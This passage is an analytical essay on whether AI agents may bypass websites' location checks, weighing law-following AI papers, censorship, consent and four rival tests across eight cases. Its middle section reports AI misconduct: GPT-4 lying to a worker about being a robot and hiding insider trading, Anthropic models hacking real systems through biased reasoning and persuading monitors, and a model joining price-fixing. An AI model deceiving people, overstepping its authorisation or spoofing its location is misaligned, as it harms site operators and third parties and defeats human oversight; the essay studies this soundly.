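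Developers may be at legal risk too. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG* (2007), in which Ticketmaster prevailed over RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce tickets. RMG had also routed the brokers' requests through many of its own internet addresses so that they were less likely to be blocked. Goldman suggests that courts will now look closely at how much a provider helps its users, and that a provider that helps enough could become legally responsible. Comet's assistant worked through the user's own computer, whereas a company that runs an agent in its own data centre and picks a proxy in another country for it does much more, and looks closer to RMG.

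### Amazon's block on Muse

On 20 September Amazon also began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent. Constantin reports that users saw the message "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon's Conditions of Use". Amazon complained that Muse did not identify itself while browsing and appeared to store customers' login details. Meta had already declined to remove Amazon from the service and had said that Muse could not see people's passwords.

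An Amazon spokesperson said that such agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". These two demands are in tension because an agent that operates openly is easy to exclude. OpenAI has accepted that risk for ChatGPT's cloud browser, which identifies itself by signing its requests. Most developers will be reluctant to follow if open agents lose access to large shops while disguised ones keep it.

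It makes more sense for an agent to disclose that it is software when it faces a location check, because a site that allows agents has no reason to reject it on that basis. If the agent poses as a person, the site will not know that it needs to ask for the user's location separately.

### What models do when a rule is in the way

Developers have seen models break rules under pressure for years. Before GPT-4's release in 2023, testers had it ask a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep software out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, it falsely claimed to have a vision impairment. In another 2023 test, Apollo Research had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure to make money. It traded illegally on an inside tip and hid the reason from its manager. However, GPT-4 is much too old to indicate how current models behave.

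Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four newer incidents, in which its models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking exercises. The company had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it to them. Anthropic at first thought that the models had simply believed what they were told. After a closer look, it concluded that they had shown "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had pursued the task recklessly.

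The models failed in different ways. When Anthropic reran parts of the worst incident with clearer signs that the internet was real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to mention possible harm but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. Hints that nobody had authorised the attack made the model much less likely to proceed. A site that states the legal reason for its location check might therefore stop one model and have little effect on another.

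Anthropic then built simulated versions to compare models. In one, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that they were in a simulation, so the 30% may overstate how often they would do the same to a real system.

*Claude's Constitution* warned against this kind of reasoning in January, six months before Anthropic disclosed the first incidents. It asks Claude to take particular care before concluding that a situation is unreal or that a safeguard does not apply. A written rule does not guarantee that a model will follow it, although Anthropic found that biased reasoning declined over successive model releases.

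### How far this applies to location checks

Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody has told Claude to carry out an attack. The models were also running without the safeguards on Anthropic's public products. Anthropic searched about 481 million internal transcripts and found no other incident as serious. But that search would not have counted an agent that quietly switched to a Canadian address to open a series, because doing so is far less serious than breaking into a company.

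Still, the biased reasoning in these incidents resembles the motivated reasoning that could lead an agent to decide that a location block is commercial rather than legally required. An agent also usually has worse evidence at a location check. Mythos 5 had plenty of signs that it was on the real internet, whereas most refusals come without a reason. And because the stakes look small, a model trained to avoid serious harm may not hesitate to bypass the block.

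A milder example in the same assessment may be closer to shopping and streaming. In a simulated business, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing, although it had earlier described the practice as unethical. It had no instruction to attack anything, only a commercial goal that a rule restricted, much like an agent looking for the cheapest subscription.

The assessment also gives some support to having a separate model classify a block. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident without the task history, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But one set of monitors that read the original model's reasoning missed the incident because the reasoning persuaded them. A model that classifies location checks should therefore not see the agent's argument for going ahead.

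### A test that would measure it

None of these tests involved location, but a direct test would not be hard to build. Researchers could set up a mock shop, betting site and streaming service that each refuse visitors from the user's country, then give an agent a task on each site and a tool for changing its apparent location. The refusal notice would cite a law in some runs, a licensing contract in others, and no reason in the rest. For each version, researchers would record how often the agent changed its apparent location, asked the user, or reported that it could not finish.

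Comparing the versions would show whether the agent respects legal reasons more than commercial ones, and what it does when no reason is given. A second set of runs could put more pressure on the agent to finish, for instance by telling it that an earlier agent had failed. Researchers could also ask a chatbot that can't use a VPN itself about the same situations, to see whether it recommends one.

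The test would need a fair number of runs. If an agent spoofed its location 5% of the time, there would be a 36% chance of seeing no spoofing in 20 runs, but less than a 1% chance of seeing none in 100. A 5% rate would be far too high to overlook in an agent with a million users.

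## Should an agent treat only legally required checks as binding?

The arguments for law-following AI give an agent good reason to respect a regulatory geofence, but they do not show that it may bypass every location check that no law requires. Three other tests avoid some of the mistakes that the legal-requirement test causes, but lead to different ones.

### The case for the test

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that an AI agent should serve its principal loyally but refuse to break the law. They contrast such an agent with an "AI henchman", which obeys a law only when breaking it would get its principal into trouble, much as a drug smuggler keeps to the speed limit.

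An agent that must sometimes refuse its principal needs rules for when to do so. If the developer writes them, a small and unrepresentative group decides what millions of users may do. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini, which in 2024 produced pictures of racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Critics concluded that the company's staff had built their own politics into it. Laws in a republic have a better claim to obedience, because elected legislatures pass them and independent courts review them. Kolt and colleagues add that the public can write to legislators and comment on proposed regulations, but has little say in the documents that AI companies write for their models.

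Law also has practical advantages. People broadly agree on where to find it, since governments and courts publish constitutions, statutes, regulations and decisions. O'Keefe and colleagues think legal rules are usually clearer than moral principles, and a court can decide when people disagree about what a rule means.

An agent has good reason to respect New Jersey's gambling geofence because the state legislature authorised online casinos, the regulator published the location rules, and a casino that thinks a rule unlawful can challenge it in court. The location check in the music app that charges €12 in Ireland and €4 elsewhere has no comparable backing, since the app's pricing department chose those prices and could change them at any time.

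A visitor also owes a business very little before agreeing to its terms. If agents deferred to every location check, they would enforce price differences against the people they work for. An Australian's agent, told to find the cheapest software licence, would have to help keep Australian prices high. In the EU, an agent might respect blocks that traders have no right to impose. Firms can already detect proxies, close accounts and sue, and it is not obvious why a customer's agent should help enforce their location checks.

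That argument shows that the agent need not always defer, but it does not show that the agent may lie. The Australian's agent could buy from a rival, or report that the same licence costs less in the United States and do nothing more. O'Keefe and colleagues say that constraints other than the law and its principal's wishes may apply to an agent, and Kolt and colleagues describe legal alignment as a "lower bound". Neither paper claims that an agent may do anything the law does not forbid.

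### Which laws the authors mean

O'Keefe and colleagues are unsure which laws an agent should follow. They think the central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as negligence) matter much more than niche areas. They mention breach of contract as one way to break the law at a computer, but do not include contract law among those central areas. In one of their scenarios, an AI agent poses as a person in an online chat group and extorts money from a teenager. In the footnotes that mark likely violations of law, they also note that the agent's presence breaks the chat service's terms.

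Kolt and colleagues list agency, tort and property law as private-law options, and criminal, constitutional and international law as public-law options. Contract law is missing there too. Copyright appears in a worked example, where a coding agent building a website must check licences and must not copy protected material without permission.

Neither list names the gambling, securities or data rules behind most regulatory geofences, although wilfully breaching some of the rules behind geofences, including sanctions, is a crime. O'Keefe and colleagues also think their case is strongest for agents that exercise government power, and are unsure how far it extends to other agents. An agent that buys season passes exercises no such power, so their case applies less clearly to it.

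### Contract and copyright are law too

Courts enforce a site's terms of use and a film's copyright, so a test that ignores both does not fully follow the law. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that people who want legislation to solve AI safety overlook contracts, which govern even the fine details of economic activity. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) includes copyright and contract law in the legal baseline for agents, and rejects the idea that dealings become "extra-legal" because an agent conducts them.

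A defender of the test can answer that a contract is a different sort of obligation, because the parties make it for themselves, either can release the other, and the usual remedy for a breach is compensation rather than punishment. The legitimacy argument is also weaker for a site's terms, because voters have some influence over general contract law but none over a streaming service's limits on where subscribers may watch.

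This reply works for an ordinary breach, such as watching an Irish catalogue from Chicago. It works less well for copyright law, which legislatures wrote and which protects people outside the contract. It fails when the agent enters an invented address to get a discount, because fraud is a crime and O'Keefe and colleagues most want agents to obey criminal law. They also note that a party can cancel a contract if it agreed because of the other side's fraudulent or material misrepresentation. The music app might therefore be able to cancel the €4 sale.

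Supporters could repair the test by adding that an agent must not commit a crime or a civil wrong while passing a commercial geoblock. But the answer would then depend on what the agent does rather than on why the operator runs the check. That is the rule of law-following AI, and under it the distinction between legally required and commercial checks would no longer matter much.

### When the law binds only the operator

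New Jersey requires casinos to check players' locations, but that part of its code sets no penalty for a player who defeats the check. A critic could argue that lawmakers chose not to bind the player, and that an agent that respects their decision to require the check should perhaps respect that choice too.

Lawmakers probably regulate casinos because a few licensed firms are easier to supervise than thousands of players, not because they want people in Nevada to get in. An agent that helps a Nevada player past the check causes the casino to take an illegal bet. Sanctions law expressly forbids people to cause a violation, but for gambling, the argument against helping relies more on the law's purpose than on its wording.

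O'Keefe and colleagues would probably accept an appeal to purpose. They compare the AI henchman to the "bad man" described by the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who cares about the law only because he may be penalized for breaking it. An agent like that would get past most casino checks, because players are seldom punished. O'Keefe and colleagues prefer an agent that treats legal rules as standards for its own conduct, an attitude that the philosopher H.L.A. Hart called the "internal point of view".

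*The Law-Following AI Framework* describes a problem with this. An agent that follows only the letter of a law may find a loophole that defeats its purpose, but one that follows the spirit has to judge what the law is for, which brings back the moral disagreement that law-following was supposed to avoid. The problem is minor for a casino check, whose purpose is obvious, and greater for Polymarket's restriction in Japan, which covers the website but not the API and comes with no explanation.

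In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) points out a more basic problem. The law imposes duties on persons, and AI agents are not persons, so at present an agent cannot itself break the law. One solution, which O'Keefe calls the "fictive approach", is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. For the Nevada player, that depends on the laws that apply to players, not on the casino's duty to check. The fictive approach could therefore permit an act that the legal-requirement test forbids.

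O'Keefe would rather have the law place actual duties on agents. A state that did so could forbid agents to give casinos a false location, and the argument about players would no longer matter.

### Blocks that a censoring government orders

Governments can use regulatory geofences to censor. WordPress, for example, has blocked individual blogs for visitors from Turkey or Russia at a government's request. An agent that treated only legally required checks as binding would respect those blocks. It could bypass a location check to get its principal a discount on a music app, but not to help them read a banned article about an election.

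Supporters can reply that their argument never covered such orders. O'Keefe and colleagues base the legitimacy of law on elected legislatures and independent courts, so a decree from a government without them has a much weaker claim to legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues say that a robustly aligned system will clearly not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They find less extreme laws harder to judge, and warn that a system that chooses which laws to follow could erode the rule of law.

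The agent or its developer would then have to decide which orders deserve respect. The order against Yahoo came from a court in a democracy and restricted what people in France could see. Most people would distinguish it from an order to hide reports of election fraud, but that is a political judgement. An American who thinks almost all speech should be free might reject both.

Kolt and colleagues suggest international human rights as one possible standard. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", but lets states restrict it by law where necessary for purposes such as public order or the rights of others. This standard helps with the election reports, but it helps less if a Turkish court has blocked a blog for libel, because the agent cannot easily tell whether the blog libelled a minister or just embarrassed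 him.

Many censored readers are blocked by their own government, which filters connections inside the country, rather than by a location check. The operator of the foreign news site is willing to serve them. The legal-requirement test does not apply to such a filter, because no site operator runs it. The agent still has to consider the reader's safety, since local law may punish people for using a VPN.

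### When millions of agents make the same choice

Copyright owners tolerate a good deal of infringement. Slate's *Tolerated Use* reports that the film company Fox invited a band that had used its material without permission to the premiere of the fourth *Die Hard* film. According to the article, media companies never tolerate piracy on a scale that threatens their industry. Wu's *Tolerated Use* (2008) describes an emerging arrangement in which people use works unless the owner objects, and proposes that owners adopt "no action" policies for uses they are willing to tolerate.

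Tolerance of location spoofing may likewise depend on how many people do it. Suppose a streaming service with a million subscribers loses €2 a month on each one who spoofs a location. A stricter check would cost it €50,000 a month, including lost business from honest customers it wrongly refuses. The check pays for itself once more than 25,000 subscribers (2.5%) are spoofing. If only 5,000 people set up a VPN, the service loses €10,000 a month and keeps its existing check. If agents raise the number to 100,000, it loses €200,000 a month and brings in the stricter check, which locks out some honest travellers.

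A supporter of the test could reply that each user is only doing what people with VPNs have always done, and that the service can protect itself. Widespread evasion might even persuade film companies to sell their work everywhere at once. This is a fair answer for one person but a poor one for a developer, whose decision about how an agent behaves applies to every user. Kolt and colleagues make the general point that actions harmless when humans take them can become harmful at the speed and scale of AI.

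Scale is also an argument against agents that obey every check. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, compare automatic compliance to perfect enforcement, which people often resent even when they approve of the law, as with traffic rules. They cite research on moving the EU's data protection law from selective enforcement to automatic monitoring across the internet. Rules that regulators rarely enforce could start to have real effects, even where legislators never intended such aggressive enforcement. They conclude that, for many laws, an agent should probably not comply perfectly.

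Other writers worry about the effect on law itself. *The right to break the law?* (Custers, 2023) argues that perfect enforcement through technology hinders the development of legal systems. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* criticises the hope that AI could eliminate deviant behaviour, and considers the consequences for constitutional democracy.

Courts have designed location rules expecting that some people will get through. The Paris judge ordered Yahoo to act although the experts' best method would still have missed about one French visitor in ten, and the EU's Court of Justice held that a geoblock can be effective even if people can get around it with a VPN. If agents did most people's browsing and refused to bypass any check, they would close gaps that judges had knowingly left open. They would also fully enforce blocks that go further than the law requires.

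A court that excuses a publisher for an imperfect block does not thereby give visitors permission to bypass it. Even if an agent refuses to bypass the block, a person can still use a VPN themselves, so enforcement remains imperfect.

Location checks have worked tolerably well partly because evading them takes some effort. Agents would upset this balance if they always evaded checks, and could end evasion altogether if they always obeyed. A more sensible agent would stop, explain the refusal and let the person decide what to do next. Even the explanation needs care under sanctions law, because OFAC penalised Exodus for what its staff told users.

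### Three rival tests

The simplest alternative is that an agent must never assert a false location, whatever the reason for the check. The agent then does not need to know why a site has blocked it, which it can rarely find out. The rule would also give sites a reason to trust agents, which is harder to do when some agents lie to music apps. If a New Jersey casino knew that agents never lied about location, it could rely more on what the Newark woman's agent told it.

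This test still lets an agent decline to give a location, or look for the same article on a site that has no check. The agent may not click the box declaring that a student in Amsterdam is in Belgium, but it may find the student a printed edition of Anne Frank's diary in a library. The problem is that the test treats a censor's block exactly like a casino's, and makes a firm's mistaken block binding.

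An agent could instead weigh how much bypassing a check would harm people other than its principal. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that computer scientists have good ideas about how to make an agent do what its principal wants, but have neglected the third parties who deal with it, who are central to agency law. The workshop report by O'Keefe and colleagues describes a related view, that an agent belongs to a network of relationships and may owe duties to many people. Under this test, an agent may help a Cuban read a recipe that a hosting company has blocked, but may not bypass Bluesky's block in Mississippi, because doing so could get the company fined.

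The agent would have to estimate harms it cannot see. An €8 saving on the music app may cost the firm the full €8 or nothing. An agent with a task to finish may choose the lowest estimate. Someone also has to decide whether a firm's lost profit counts as harm when it comes from a price difference that many people consider unfair. No electorate has decided how to weigh these harms, so this test lacks the legitimacy that made law attractive.

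A third possibility is that the agent should do only what its principal could rightfully do themselves from where they are. Nowicki's comparison with physical travel is more permissive, because it asks what the user could do after flying to Chicago. The idea draws on a general rule of agency law, cited by O'Keefe and colleagues, that an agent may perform only acts that the principal could lawfully perform. The word "rightfully" extends that rule to cover contracts and other people's rights. If Polymarket refuses a New Yorker, the agent may not get around the refusal for them, but it need not avoid anything the New Yorker could rightfully do.

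O'Keefe points out that the fictive approach misses rules that apply only to AI, because a human cannot break them. The in-person test resembles that approach and has the same gap. For example, the woman in Newark may place a bet herself, but the casino's terms forbid her to use a bot. Amazon will sell her a kettle but turn away her agent. The test also applies to one person at a time, so it misses the effects of scale. Where the law on individuals is unsettled, as it is for people who stream through VPNs, the test doesn't resolve the question for an agent either.

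### What the principal's consent can settle

Each of these tests works better if the agent asks its principal before it changes an apparent location. The woman in Dublin may know that she will be in Chicago next week, or that a rival service has the same matches. She may prefer missing the matches to risking an account she has had for ten years. Kolt and colleagues note that agency law sometimes requires an agent to ask for clarification. Asking also prevents an arrangement that O'Keefe and colleagues fear, in which an agent hides its lawbreaking from its principal, who can then plausibly deny knowing about it.

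When the agent asks for permission, it has to tell the user what she would be agreeing to. In this case, it should explain that the app blocks visitors from Ireland, that the agent could make her appear to be in the United States, and that the app might close her account if it detected this. If the agent only asks "Shall I continue?", she might say yes without knowing what it is about to do.

A user can consent only to risks that are hers to take. She can accept the loss of her own account, but she cannot waive a film producer's copyright or exempt a company from sanctions. Under agency law, as O'Keefe and colleagues explain, agents have no duty to follow instructions that could expose them to legal penalties, and they remain liable if they break the law on orders. A New Yorker who tells the agent to go ahead with a trade on Polymarket does not make the trade any more lawful, and the log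 is now evidence that the New Yorker knew about the block.

An operator's consent counts for more when a location check is commercial than when it is legally required. If a streaming service agrees that a subscriber may watch from abroad, and its own licence permits this, the subscriber breaks no terms. But an American exchange cannot waive the sanctions on Iran, and giving permission without a licence from OFAC would only add to the evidence against it.

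### Eight cases

The table shows whether each test would let an agent give a false location. It classifies a block as commercial if its only basis is a private licence, although the Anne Frank judgment makes that debatable.

| Case | Legal-requirement test | Never assert a false location | Weigh harm to third parties | Do what the principal could rightfully do in person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An Irish subscriber on holiday in Chicago wants her Irish catalogue | Yes | No | Probably | No, if the terms forbid it |
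| A shopper in Dublin looks at American prices on an open website | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless she has agreed not to |
| An Irish buyer invents a foreign address to pay €4 instead of €12 | Yes | No | Probably not | No |
| A New Yorker trades on Polymarket's international site | No | No | Probably not | No |
| A man in Tehran trades on an American exchange | No | No | Probably not | No, under American law |
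| A student in Isfahan reads published lecture notes on a host that blocks all of Iran | Yes, if sanctions exempt them | No | Yes | Depends on the host's terms |
| A reader in Russia opens a blog that its host blocks there on government orders | No | No | Probably | Depends on whose law counts |
| A betting firm has an agent test the firm's own check | No, on a strict reading | No, on a strict reading | Yes | Yes |

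The ban on false locations gives "no" in every row because every case involves a false location. Judging that test requires looking at the agent's other options.

All four tests give the same answer for the New Yorker and the man in Tehran, but for different reasons. If the law changed to allow the New Yorker's trade and Polymarket still chose to exclude Americans, the legal-requirement test's answer would change to "yes", but the in-person test's would still be "no". In Tehran, the harm test relies on the penalty the exchange could face. An agent that gave enough weight to the man's wish to protect his savings might help him anyway and expose the exchange to that penalty.

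The subscriber in Chicago pays for the service, and her viewing costs the firm almost nothing. The harm test probably permits it, unless an American broadcaster loses a sale. The in-person test forbids it because she agreed to terms that limit where she can see each title. People who disagree about this case differ on how much a term matters when breaking it hurts hardly anyone. In Lisbon, EU portability rules entitle her to her Irish catalogue, so the in-person test would permit her to watch it, and even the ban on false locations need not stop her agent.

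Looking at American prices from Dublin does so little harm that a ban on it seems rigid. The agent can often choose the American version of the site from a menu, which misleads nobody. If the site has no menu, the shopper loses some useful information because of a rule that mainly helps in other cases.

Only the legal-requirement test allows the invented address, because no law required the music app to charge different prices. That result is hard to defend when the buyer may have committed fraud.

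The case of the student in Isfahan is the best argument against an absolute ban on false locations. American sanctions generally exempt published information, and her reading harms nobody. Under the ban, her agent could ask the lecturer for a copy of the notes, which might take a week. Under the legal-requirement test, she could read them at once, but only if the agent correctly identified the exemption. The in-person test may not help her, because the host's terms may exclude everyone in Iran.

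An agent could also learn too crude a rule. O'Keefe and colleagues warn in their workshop report that a law-following system might learn during training to refuse people based on a proxy for a protected characteristic. An agent that learned to associate Persian with sanctions could turn away Iranians living in Toronto as well as the student.

Under the legal-requirement test, the censor's order binds an agent helping the reader in Russia unless the test's supporters add an exception for illegitimate laws. Under the harm test, the agent can probably bypass the check, but it has to consider the risk that the government will retaliate by blocking every blog on the host. Under the in-person test, the answer depends on whether "rightfully" refers to Russian law or to the human right to receive information. Even an agent that never gives a false location could look for a copy of the post on a site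 without a check.

The betting firm's case shows that the legal-requirement test and the ban on false locations both need an exception. The firm's test sends a false location to a geofence the law requires, so strict versions of either rule would forbid it, even though it helps the firm obey the law. The firm has agreed to the deception and nobody else is misled. But anyone can claim to own a website, and one of Anthropic's models assumed that a hacking exercise covered a real company. Before starting, the agent could ask the firm to prove ownership by publishing a code on the site, and it could use a test account so that no real bet goes through.
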